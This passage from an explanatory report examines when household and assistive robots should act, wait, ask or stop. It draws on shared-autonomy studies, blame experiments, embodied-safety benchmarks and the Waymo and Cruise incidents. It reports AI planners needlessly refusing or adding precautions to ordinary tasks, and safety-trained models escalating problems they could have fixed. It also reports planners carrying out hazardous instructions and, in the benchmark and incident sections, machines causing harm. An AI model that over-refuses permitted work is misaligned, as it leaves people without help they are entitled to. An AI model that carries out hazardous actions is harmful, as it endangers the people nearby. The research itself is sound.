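Here d is the distance to the nearest target, and D is the distance beyond which the software gives no help. If D is 20 cm, confidence is 0 when d is 25 cm and 0.75 when d is 5 cm.

When the software has zero confidence, the person steers alone, so this works much like a no-action rule. It keeps the software from pulling the arm the wrong way, but on a cluttered table the software may not become confident until the hand has almost reached its target. Blending also leaves the combined movement unchecked, so if the person steers left around a vase and the software steers right, the average of the two safe paths may hit the vase.

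### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell's alternative, hindsight optimization, keeps a probability for every goal and helps from the start. It scores each joystick input u by how well the input serves each goal g from the arm's current position x:

score of u under g = exp(V(x, g) − Q(x, u, g))

V is the cost-to-go, the total cost remaining on the best route to the goal. Q is the same total if the person first makes input u. An ideal input adds nothing, so it scores exp(0) = 1, while an input that adds 2 units of cost scores exp(−2) = 0.14. If a cup and a bottle are equally likely goals at first, and the person's input is ideal for the cup but adds 2 units for the bottle, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the cup to 88%.

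The software counts only the person's inputs as evidence of their goal. If it also counted its own movements, any drift towards the cup would raise its estimated probability that the person wanted the cup.

The software then chooses the movement a with the lowest expected cost-to-go:

expected cost of a = Σ P(g) × Q(x, u, a, g)

The software uses the same calculation that favoured fetching a glass over squeezing lemons, but with penalties instead of rewards. If the cup and the bottle are together at the far end of the table, moving forward brings the hand closer to both, so the arm moves forward even when the two are equally likely. If they are equally likely and the hand is midway between them, the pulls to the left and right cancel out, so the software adds nothing without needing a separate rule for doing nothing. If one is 80% likely and the other 20%, the net pull towards the likelier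 one is 60% of full strength.

The method can help with several goals at once, but it never acts in order to learn which one is right, because it assumes that the goal will become known a moment later. Suppose the hand is midway between two cups, each four seconds away. The software calculates the remaining time as four seconds, on the assumption that the right cup will be known before the hand moves. If no further information arrived, the hand would go to the wrong cup half the time and need another eight seconds to cross back, so the average would be eight seconds. A one-second question would cut that to five, but the calculation leaves out this benefit because it assumes the answer will arrive without a question. That assumption is reasonable with a joystick, since the person's steering continues to indicate the goal, but much less reasonable for a household robot whose owner has left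 the room.

### Faster, but with "a mind of its own"

In a study by Javdani and colleagues, ten people with experience in robotics used both blending and hindsight optimization to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished significantly faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joysticks less. Yet their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization. When rating how much they would like to use each system, they gave blending 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.1. With only ten people, neither result was statistically significant, but participants felt significantly more in control with blending. One recognised that hindsight optimization was faster but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

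The joystick recordings showed that some people who liked the constant help let the arm do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the constant help. One of them still finished faster with it, so if speed had been the only measure, this unwanted help would have looked like a success.

People's preferences changed when the task was harder. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, asked 23 able-bodied people to spear one of three bites of food with a fork held by a robot arm. The joystick controlled only two kinds of movement at a time, so people had to press a button to switch between three modes. Each person tried both methods, as well as steering alone and full autonomy, in which the robot itself chose the bite.

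Blending gave no help 69% of the time, and its help took an average of 29.4 seconds to begin. With hindsight optimization, people finished in an average of 18.5 seconds, usually before blending would have begun to help. They also speared their bite more often than with blending or without help, and 8 of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch modes. This time they ranked hindsight optimization above blending, although they again felt less in control.

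Javdani and colleagues attribute the change to when the hard part of each task came. In the first task, the hand needed little turning until it was near the object, by which point blending could help. In the feeding task, people had to turn the fork downwards at the start, which took tedious mode switching, and blending began to help only afterwards. The loss from doing nothing, d in the earlier threshold (c − d) / (b + c), was therefore largest when the software was least certain of the person's goal, so a robot that waits for certainty can miss the part of a job that people want help with.

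The 29.4 seconds shouldn't count against every confidence threshold, though, because the blending software measured confidence by distance to the food rather than by how likely the person was to want each bite. Software that started helping when the probability for one bite reached, say, 60% might have begun much earlier.

Full autonomy was the fastest method, but people on average ranked it below steering alone, though the difference was not significant. One participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Hindsight optimization could also be unhelpful after it had found the right goal. When the camera misjudged the position of a bite, the software kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it. A better estimate of the person's goal wouldn't prevent that. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting when the person is struggling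 against the software and reducing the help.

### Sharing a table with a robot

The same researchers also tested a task in which the robot had its own work to do. A person tied ribbons around four boxes while a two-armed robot stamped them, and the two got in each other's way if they chose the same box. One version of the robot stamped in a fixed random order. A predict-then-act version waited until it was 50% confident which box the person would take, then committed to a different one. The hindsight version kept updating its prediction and could change its plan at any moment.

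The table gives averages for the 26 people in the analysis. A collision means that the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's.

| Robot's method | Robot's working time | Time until both finished | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 46.4 s | 58.6 s | 12 of 26 |
| Predict, then act | 56.7 s | 60.6 s | 8 of 26 |
| Hindsight optimization | 64.6 s | 65.9 s | 0 of 26 |

The hindsight robot was the slowest and the only one that never got too close. People spent an average of 0.46 seconds waiting for it, compared with 1.62 seconds for the fixed-order robot. The researchers write in the abstract that the method also led to less idle time than predict-then-act, but the only significant difference they report is with the fixed order.

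Participants' ratings depended on whether there had been a collision, not on the method. The fixed-order robot averaged 5.6 out of 7 without a collision and 4.4 with one. The slowest robot averaged 5.3, which wasn't significantly lower than the others. In this task, people seem to have minded a robot that got in their way more than one that took several seconds longer.

### CLIPS: combining words with actions

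A joystick produces a steady stream of evidence, but a household robot may get one sentence and a few actions. CLIPS, the system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, combines the two. It assumes that the person has a plan for both partners, carries out their own part, and sometimes describes some of the remaining steps aloud. Its belief follows

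P(goal, plan | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(plan | goal) × P(words | plan) × P(actions | plan)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A language model estimates how likely the words are, given the steps in the plan, and a planning program estimates how likely the actions are.

In one example, a person puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" without specifying how many. Suppose the robot starts out considering a table for three and a table for four equally likely. Suppose also that people stop after the third plate to ask for cutlery 60% of the time when setting three places and 10% of the time when setting four. The robot's belief that the table is for three rises to 86%, and it fetches three forks and three knives.

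CLIPS, like hindsight optimization, excludes the robot's own behaviour from the evidence. This matters especially for a robot that can choose to do nothing, because CLIPS assumes that the person planned for both partners. If the robot's past inaction counted as evidence, the robot might infer that the person's plan never needed its help, and so continue to do nothing.

The researchers asked 100 people in the United States to judge puzzles from the game with doors, keys and gems. Each person watched a player make some moves and give an instruction, then chose the gems the player probably wanted and the help the robot should give. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a method's answers rose and fell exactly with people's average answers.

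| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people on goals | Correlation with people on help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Participants gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. The median participant's choices of help correlated at 0.87 with the group average, so CLIPS was closer to the consensus than most individuals were. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, is long out of date, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

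In 25 household problems without human judges, CLIPS gave all the help that was needed, but 13% of the help it chose was wrong, so its errors were unwanted help rather than missing help. CLIPS also can't decide to ask a question, because it chooses actions by hindsight optimization. Its developers leave adding this ability to future work.

The human judges were onlookers, and a program played the person receiving help. If a robot agrees with onlookers about which door to unlock, that is good evidence that it understood the instruction. It is weaker evidence that a person would like the robot to unlock the door for them, since people in the grasping study disliked some help even though it took them where they wanted to go.

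### Blame for doing nothing

People may also judge a robot after something has gone wrong. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran the first experiments comparing moral judgements of robots and humans, with 316 people online. Such experiments typically use a story in which a repairman or an advanced repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train that will kill four miners. Switching the train to a side track would save them but kill another miner. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed it more when it didn't.

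Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the comparison with 503 people in Japan. They then ran a second version in Japan and the United States, in which saving the four meant dropping a worker through a chute. Participants rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible.

| Experiment | Robot acts | Human acts | Robot does nothing | Human does nothing |
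|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the train, Japan | 36.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Opening the chute, both countries | 42.4 | 41.2 | 23.7 | 14.3 |

People blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, and about as much as the human for acting. But in both experiments, the robot that acted received more blame than the robot that did nothing. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports three other studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action. Which of the two draws more blame therefore seems to depend on the story and the participants, while the extra blame for a robot compared with a human is more consistent.

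Even that extra blame is modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation in pooled results from more than 3,000 Americans cited by Komatsu and colleagues. An earlier Japanese study didn't find the effect, and in the second experiment it wasn't significant among the Americans alone. It was larger among people who had said beforehand that opening the chute was permissible, where the gap between robot and human was about 17 points in both countries. The figures also exclude people who rejected the idea of judging a robot morally or blamed its designers instead. Among participants who read about a robot in the second experiment, these were 19% of the Japanese and 25% of the Americans.

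Small changes to the story can remove the effect. When Malle and Scheutz added drawings, the effect appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. They also report that it can disappear when the wording draws attention to the victims, for example by describing the choice as directing the train "toward the single miner".

Results differ for agents in other roles. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), the agent only gave advice. Robots that recommended inaction received an average blame score of 5.26, compared with 3.39 for humans who did the same. There was inconclusive evidence that people blamed robots more for recommending inaction than for recommending action. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a military dilemma in which people blamed a human drone pilot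 far more for cancelling a strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. People also don't always prefer robots that save the most people. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes rescue dilemmas in which doing nothing wasn't possible, and people preferred a robot that saved one innocent victim to one that saved two people who had caused the accident.

The robot in the mine knows exactly what will happen if it does nothing, so these experiments don't test whether people would excuse a household robot that takes no action because it can't tell what someone wants. The experiments are closer to the case of the smoking pan, where the danger is plain and only the cook's intention is in doubt.

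Blame is also a poor substitute for harm in setting a robot's payoffs. In the chute story, a robot built to minimise blame would do nothing and let four people die instead of one. In the feeding study, five of the eight people who failed to spear a bite under full autonomy criticised the algorithm, but when people shared control with the software, they didn't blame it for failures such as a misaligned fork. Shared control might therefore reduce complaints without reducing mistakes, and a company that relied on complaints to find faults would miss some.

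### The burden of questions

A robot can avoid both unwanted and missing help by asking, but then the person has to answer. Javdani and colleagues argue that people would find it frustrating to be consulted whenever the software is unsure. They cite earlier research on interactive machine learning for this claim and didn't test it themselves.

Their feeding study shows how useful it could have been to ask people what they wanted. Except under full autonomy, participants said aloud which bite they wanted while the camera was still scanning the plate. The researchers used the answer only to check whether the person got the right bite, and the software still had to infer the choice from the joystick. If the software had used the answer, it would have had the goal before the arm began to line up with the food. The study is therefore good evidence that helping under uncertainty can work better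 than waiting for certainty, but it doesn't show that either works better than asking.

People can easily tolerate one question before one bite, but a meal of 40 bites would need 40 questions, and by the tenth the person might prefer to steer the robot themselves. Questions from household planners would add up too. KnowNo's kitchen robot asked for help on 67% of its tasks. At that rate, someone who makes 20 requests a day would get about 13 questions. The rate doesn't measure how bad those interruptions would be.

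Evidence from language-model planners doesn't settle the matter. The people who rated GOOD's longer conversations highly were judging exchanges with a simulated householder, so the robot hadn't interrupted anyone. BALI's robot worked with real people, but three short trials are too few to compare how much a question and a wrong step annoy them. The interruption penalty k in the earlier formulas is still a guess. Researchers could estimate it by interrupting people during ordinary chores, measuring how much longer the chores take, and letting the participants choose between another question and a robot that sometimes guesses wrong.

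### From three bites to a whole kitchen

In all these tasks, the software's list of possible goals included the person's true goal, whether that was one of three objects, three bites, four boxes or four gems. The success of hindsight optimization therefore supports helping early when the list is complete. It doesn't show whether early help works when the true goal is missing from the list, as it would be if someone in the feeding study wanted the napkin beside the plate.

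Mistakes in the joystick studies were also easy to correct. The arm's software recalculated its help 50 times a second, so a push in the wrong direction could end almost as soon as the person resisted it. BALI's robot recalculated far more slowly, and some household mistakes, such as squeezing lemons for the wrong drink, can't be undone. The joystick studies therefore support letting a robot fetch a glass before it knows which drink the person wants, but not letting it squeeze the lemons that early.

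The findings about people probably carry over to language-model planners better than the findings about inferring goals. People can lose their sense of control even to a robot that understands them perfectly, and a longer list of possible goals would not obviously change that, though more time with the robot might. One participant in the grasping study disliked hindsight optimization at first but began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Participants had only a short session with each method, whereas someone who relied on a robot arm at every meal would have months to get used to its behavior or grow tired of it.

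## Safety tests and incident records on acting and stopping

When the robot arm in the joystick studies guessed wrongly, people lost a few seconds and some of their sense of control. A household robot can do much more harm, even when it understands what the person wants. If someone asks for a hot meal, the robot might safely make noodles when the person wanted soup. It might make the soup they wanted but light the burner next to a towel. Or it might do nothing because it is unsure what to cook, while a pan left on the stove begins to smoke.

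A no-action rule like GOOD's guards only against serving the wrong goal. It depends on how the candidate goals compare with the unspecified goal, so if the robot correctly concludes that the person wants soup, the rule lets it light the burner no matter what is lying next to the flame. If a pan is smoking on the stove, the rule makes things worse, because a robot that is unsure what the person wants for dinner won't touch the stove. Robots therefore need other safeguards against serving the right goal dangerously and against doing nothing when they need to act. Researchers have tested for dangerous action much more than for harmful inaction.

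### Hazards in household tasks

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language-model planners on 750 tasks in AI2-THOR, the simulated home in which Ma and colleagues tested GOOD. The tasks included 450 hazardous ones and 300 safe ones for comparison. Most of the hazardous tasks were short, explicit instructions such as "Break the Vase". With GPT-4 as the language model, six of the nine planners never refused such an instruction, and ReAct, which refused most often, refused 10%. Judging by the final state of the simulated home, the planners brought about the hazardous result in 16% to 60% of these tasks. The planner at 16% never refused anything and was probably safer only because it failed to carry out most of what it planned.

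*SafeMind* (2025) reports that one of the nine planners, when run with the newer GPT-4o, refused 37% of the explicit hazardous instructions, up from none in the original test. However, it refused 13% of hazardous tasks with vaguer wording, down from 31%.

When a person asks a robot to break a vase, the goal is clear, so these refusals provide little evidence about a no-action rule. Fifty longer tasks are closer to everyday accidents. In one, the robot must cook a potato on the stove and then water a plant, and turn the burner off within two steps of turning it on. The table shows how four of the planners did on these tasks with GPT-4.

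| Planner | Finished safely | Finished unsafely | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARMA | 70% | 11% | 19% |
| ProgPrompt | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Lota-Bench | 49% | 28% | 23% |
| ReAct | 4% | 8% | 88% |

ReAct refused the most explicit hazards, but it finished the longer tasks unsafely twice as often as safely. The unfinished tasks could also have been harmful, since a robot that lights the burner and then gets stuck leaves it burning. The results don't distinguish that case from one in which the robot never reached the stove.

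Yin, Pang and colleagues also tried a filter that had GPT-4 inspect each planned step and halt the robot if the step looked unsafe. The filter didn't make the planners much safer without also making them worse at planning. A filter that can only halt the robot has a weakness in the potato task, because a halted robot can't turn the burner off.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ordinary requests in which the danger comes from how the robot does the job. The benchmark has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks. About a quarter of the risks call for a precaution, such as moving an oil bottle off the stove before turning the stove on, and the rest call for action afterward, such as turning the stove off after use. The simulator checks precautions just before the risky step, so a robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate fails, even though the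 final scene looks fine.

The researchers tried three prompts. One reminded the model in general terms to consider hazards, another told it to identify the risks before planning, and the third listed the exact safety conditions. Each cell of the table gives the share of tasks the model finished, then the share it finished safely.

| Model | General reminder | Identify risks first | Exact conditions listed |
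|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.3% / 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% / 38.8% | 56.3% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |

With the general reminder, GPT-4o finished 47.5% of all tasks unsafely. Asking it to identify the risks first cut that to 20% but didn't increase the share it finished safely. When the prompt listed the exact conditions, safe completions doubled. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness was noticing hazards, since they could deal with most hazards once told about them.

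With the general reminder, GPT-4o met 81.5% of the aftercare conditions but only 16.7% of the precautions. Aftercare is probably easier because the prompt lists the robot's past actions, so a model can infer from "turn on stove" that it should later turn the stove off. To take a precaution, it has to spot a hazard, such as the oil bottle, in the camera images. These percentages count only conditions that the robot's own actions triggered, so a robot can score well by doing very little. When given the exact conditions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B met 100% of the precautions it triggered but finished less than 2% of the tasks.

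These models are now well over a year old, and more recent work on the same benchmark tries to remove the hazard without abandoning the task. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that safety filters usually block the robot when it should instead fix the problem, for example by wiping the dirty plate. Their software keeps a record of objects that matter for safety, including ones the robot can no longer see. Before each step, it checks the robot's intended action and the state of the room against a set of rules, such as one against putting or leaving something flammable next to a heat source. If a rule matches, the software adds advice to the planner's prompt on how and when to remove the hazard.

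Some hazards arise only when the robot is about to do something, such as wipe a counter with a fragile bowl on it. Others, such as a lit stove, last until someone deals with them, and the method requires the robot to resolve each of these before it finishes. The method raised the safe-success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, by 30.3%. But its rules come from a fixed list of safety principles, so it gives no warning of a hazard that no principle covers.

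In IS-Bench, the simulated home changes only through the robot's own actions, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. No other person can put a pan on the stove and forget it, so the benchmark can't measure the harm that results when a robot hesitates to correct someone else's mistake.

### More choices than acting or refusing

The most recent of these benchmarks, which Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *EmbodiSafety*, gives models six possible responses:

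- proceed with the task
- refuse, because the goal itself is harmful
- clarify, because information is missing
- constrain, which means going ahead with stated precautions
- recover, which means fixing a failure without help
- escalate, which means handing the problem to a person

The test has 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 image-sequence tasks. The scenes are AI-generated and include homes, offices, factories and clinics. A response is fully correct only if the model chooses the right one of the six options, identifies the hazard and gives a workable next step. The table also shows how often a model proceeded when it should have refused, clarified, constrained or escalated, and how often it failed to proceed when it should have. In the last two columns, the first figure is for single images and the second is for sequences.

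| Model | Fully correct, single images | Fully correct, sequences | Proceeded wrongly | Needlessly cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 4.6% / 3.4% | 49.2% / 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 6.5% / 7.0% | 41.7% / 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 60.9% | 5.7% / 1.8% | 52.7% / 36.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 13.1% | 64.7% / 23.2% | 1.9% / 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% / 0.0% | 17.4% / 71.9% |

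The leading models in this test rarely proceeded when they shouldn't have, whereas in Yeke and colleagues' test most models usually acted when they should have held back. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but having alternatives to choose from probably helped. This test also includes ordinary instructions, which theirs does not, and the three leading models were needlessly cautious on between a quarter and a half of those instructions.

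Some of that needless caution would not stop the robot, because adding an unnecessary precaution also counts. The rates for sequences also appear to come from only 57 tasks. But the trade-off is clear in the results of the safety training, which eliminated Qwen3.5-4B's wrong decisions to proceed on sequences but raised its needless caution from 47% to 72%. Cui and colleagues found that the trained models also handed over to a person more often in cases where they could have fixed the failure themselves.

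In the sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases in which it had chosen the right response and identified the hazard. The scoring of precautions is lenient, because a response passes that check if it covers at least half of them. If the right precautions were to move the towel and to turn the burner off afterwards, a model could pass by mentioning only the towel.

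Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test knowledge of physical danger more directly. The first, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), drew on hospital injury reports and contains about 500,000 situations. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, a much smaller set that people checked. The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. Top models scored lower, at 74%, on judging whether a particular action would raise or lower the risk.

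In another part of the test, the model is given the robot's physical limits, such as a 20 kg lifting limit, and must point to objects the robot can safely handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Longer reasoning reduced these errors, whereas it had made models worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. The difference may be that a weight limit gives the model something definite to check. What the person wants is clear in all of these cases, so adding an unspecified goal would not prevent the robot from lifting something too heavy.

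DeepMind introduced another version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests whether a planner blocks unsafe commands to the model that moves the robot, judges whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that their new planning model beat its predecessor and other leading models on two further tests, one on following safety instructions and one on detecting people nearby. The model halted a humanoid robot when a person was close and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), still bars safety-critical uses, such as healthcare and transport, where a malfunction could injure someone.

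### Mistakes that nobody can undo

GOOD's software can reset the simulated home after a failed plan, but a real robot can't undo dropping a glass or slicing the wrong loaf. It can also damage itself. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, mentions an evaluation in which a leading model controlled a robot's hand directly. The evaluators halted the physical tests after unsafe actions damaged hardware.

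In Cui and colleagues' benchmark, a robot may recover from a failure by itself only if the failure has done no irreversible harm and a workable remedy exists. It must check that the remedy worked before it resumes. For example, a robot can move a bowl that it put on the wrong shelf, but it should call someone if the bowl has shattered where a child is walking.

When an action can't be undone, waiting can be better than acting even if the robot's confidence is above the action threshold. Suppose the person's next sentence will reveal whether they want the loaf sliced. As with proposing an action in the off-switch game, waiting is better if the delay loses less than the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − p) × c. A robot that is 95% sure passes the loaf's 90% threshold, but should still wait if the delay loses less than 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. Fetching a glass by mistake loses only 0.5, so at the same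 confidence the robot should wait only if the delay loses less than 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

Cooking needs separate treatment because a robot that stands still to avoid irreversible actions can cause an irreversible result at the stove. Food on a hot burner keeps changing whether or not the robot acts, and after a few minutes the change is as permanent as a cut. Cutting, by contrast, stops when the robot stops moving the knife, and a vase on a stable shelf doesn't break while the robot waits.

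### When stopping causes the harm

A robot that should intervene also has to do so in time. In one part of ASIMOV-2.0, a model watches a short generated video of an accident and must identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and 56% were within half a second of the moment human raters chose. Timing also matters in ordinary tasks, and Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 has an average error of 0.96 seconds when finding a key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. If a robot pours 50 ml a second, an error of that size could spill almost 50 ml of hot coffee.

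Tests like these can't show what happens when many machines stop in a real city. The best-documented cases involve self-driving taxis in San Francisco. They are useful here because each taxi had a fallback, a behaviour its designers had chosen in advance for situations it couldn't handle normally. However, the taxis were not language-model planners that rank a person's goals, and a road differs from a kitchen in many ways.

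On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government reported in *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The Associated Press reported in *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) that some had stopped inside intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

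Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may sometimes send the company a request to confirm that its choice is the safest. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the power cut also caused a spike in these requests. This created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

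Waymo suspended service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, it then announced a software update to make the cars cross such intersections "more decisively". The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often manage alone, but Waymo's account omits how many cars stalled and for how long, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

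Pausing to request confirmation is cautious and usually harmless for a single car, but it caused trouble when many cars did it at once. If a remote assistant needs 30 seconds per request and 40 cars send requests together, the last car waits 20 minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection. The interruption penalty k in the earlier formulas leaves out the harm from this delay, which depends on how many other machines have sent requests and what the waiting machine is blocking.

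Some of the stopped taxis were blocking other taxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Freeing one car might have required moving another first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. Waymo ran about 1,000 taxis in the city. Axios warned in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews in an earthquake or a fire. Household robots that rely on a remote helpdesk could have the same problem, because a power cut or network failure would disrupt many of them at once.

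### When the fallback is to move

In the Cruise crash, also in San Francisco, the car did harm by moving after the collision. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but still hit her. Fortune (2024), citing an outside review, reported that the robotaxi then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her pinned underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), and she suffered severe injuries. Cruise's statement on the review also describes the dragging.

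Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, because a stopped car can cause another collision. Here the car was wrong about what had happened, which made pulling over the most dangerous choice available. The following month, Cruise recalled the software running on 950 vehicles. In its recall notice, Cruise described the defect as software that could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary", according to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

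Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). Ordinary testing would probably miss such a rare event, so designers have to search deliberately for situations in which the fallback action is dangerous.

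A simple calculation shows how lopsided the choice can be. Suppose that staying put and blocking a lane causes 1 unit of harm if nobody is under the car, and that moving causes 10,000 units if somebody is. If q is the probability that someone is there, moving is better only when

q × 10,000 < (1 − q) × 1

This requires q to be below about 1 in 10,000. But the calculation wouldn't have protected the woman if the software had assigned a high probability to a side impact. A firm rule against moving after a collision until the car or a person has checked underneath wouldn't depend on the software classifying the crash correctly.

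The Cruise car would not have dragged anyone if it had stayed still, as many of the Waymo cars did two years later. But those stopped Waymo cars blocked San Francisco's streets. Neither always stopping nor always getting out of the way is safe in every situation, and the same is true of a robot's "no action" option.

### What safety standards mean by stopping

Safety engineers distinguish protective stops from emergency stops. The safety system triggers a protective stop to prevent harm, for example when someone steps too close, and the robot can usually resume work afterwards. An emergency stop normally lasts until someone resets the machine. Stopping can bring a robot to a safe state, in which it poses no immediate danger, but it doesn't always do so.

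The International Organization for Standardization's standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), has separate clauses for emergency stops, protective stops and normal stops. Other clauses cover holding a position, losing power and monitored standstill, in which the safety system checks that the robot isn't moving. A household planner with a single "no action" option combines these situations, which a factory designer has to consider separately.

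Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the power on. Cutting the power to an arm bolted to the floor is usually safe if brakes hold the joints in place.

A humanoid robot needs power to stay upright because its motors constantly adjust its balance, especially during a step, when its weight may be outside the area under its feet. *Beyond the Collision*, an article in the engineering trade magazine Machine Design, warns that a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, could make a walking humanoid fall and cause more harm than the original danger. If the robot were carrying a pan of hot oil, the oil would spill. The fall would be fast. A weight on top of a light one-metre pole that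 starts with a lean of 2 degrees reaches 45 degrees in a little over a second, and an unpowered robot can also fold at the knees.

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots, including humanoids, that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It is still a committee draft, so its requirements may change. According to its proposal, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks that come with a robot's mobility. The draft covers only workplaces that the public can't freely enter, and it excludes household robots. Those come under other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots, which covers humanoids only outside industry, according to an overview by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (2025).

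### Defining "no action" for each state

The simplest way for software to carry out "no action" is to send the robot no new command. This leaves the world unchanged if the robot's hands are empty and the stove is cold, but if a pan is on the heat, the food keeps cooking. Designers therefore have to decide what the robot should do in each state when it has no goal it can safely pursue. The table gives some possible definitions of "no action".

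| State of the robot or kitchen | Result of sending no command | What "no action" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Standing with empty hands | Nothing changes | Stand still |
| Holding a full glass | The glass could spill if the robot later stops or falls | Set the glass on a flat surface, then wait |
| Pouring from a bottle | The glass overflows | Turn the bottle upright, then wait |
| Holding a knife | The blade stays near people | Put the knife down away from the edge, then wait |
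| Pan on a lit burner | The food keeps cooking and may burn | Watch the pan, and turn off the burner before it becomes dangerous |
| In the middle of a step | The robot may fall | Finish the step and stand on both feet |
| Pressing against a person | The pressure continues | Don't travel, ease the force if that is safe, and call for help |

Most of these definitions include a movement, so a filter that blocks all movement would prevent most of the events they describe. In the first version of GOOD, the software doesn't call the planner when the unspecified goal ranks first. If the robot lit a burner in one round and in the next could no longer tell what the person's goal was, the published rule wouldn't make it turn the burner off while it asked its next question.

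In the 2026 version, the planner could choose to turn off the burner. If designers added a check that removes physical actions whenever no goal is certain, they would need to exempt actions that make the current state safer. They would also have to split AI2-THOR's "Toggle On/Off" into two actions, so the software could block switching a burner on but still allow switching it off. The exemption would need limits, since switching off a freezer or a medical device could do more harm than leaving it running.

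The planner could also keep a list of the lasting hazards it has created, similar to the duties in Sima and colleagues' software. Lighting the burner would add "turn off the burner" to the list, and opening the fridge would add "close the fridge". The planner would check the list before choosing to do nothing. This would cover hazards the robot caused but miss a pan that somebody else had forgotten, so the robot would need to watch for those hazards separately.

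The right choice also depends on how long the robot will wait before it decides again. If f is a fallback, s is a possible state and T is the time until the next decision, the robot should choose the fallback with the lowest expected harm:

expected harm of f = Σ P(s) × harm(f, s, T)

Suppose a robot estimates a 90% chance that a cook is watching a pan and a 10% chance that the cook has forgotten it. Turning off the burner causes 1 unit of harm if the cook is watching and none otherwise, so its expected harm is 0.9. If the cook has forgotten the pan, leaving the burner on for ten seconds might cause 0.1 units of harm, for an expected harm of 0.01. Leaving it on for ten minutes might cause 50 units, for an expected harm of 5. The robot should leave the burner on if it will check again in ten seconds, and turn it off if it won't check again for ten minutes.

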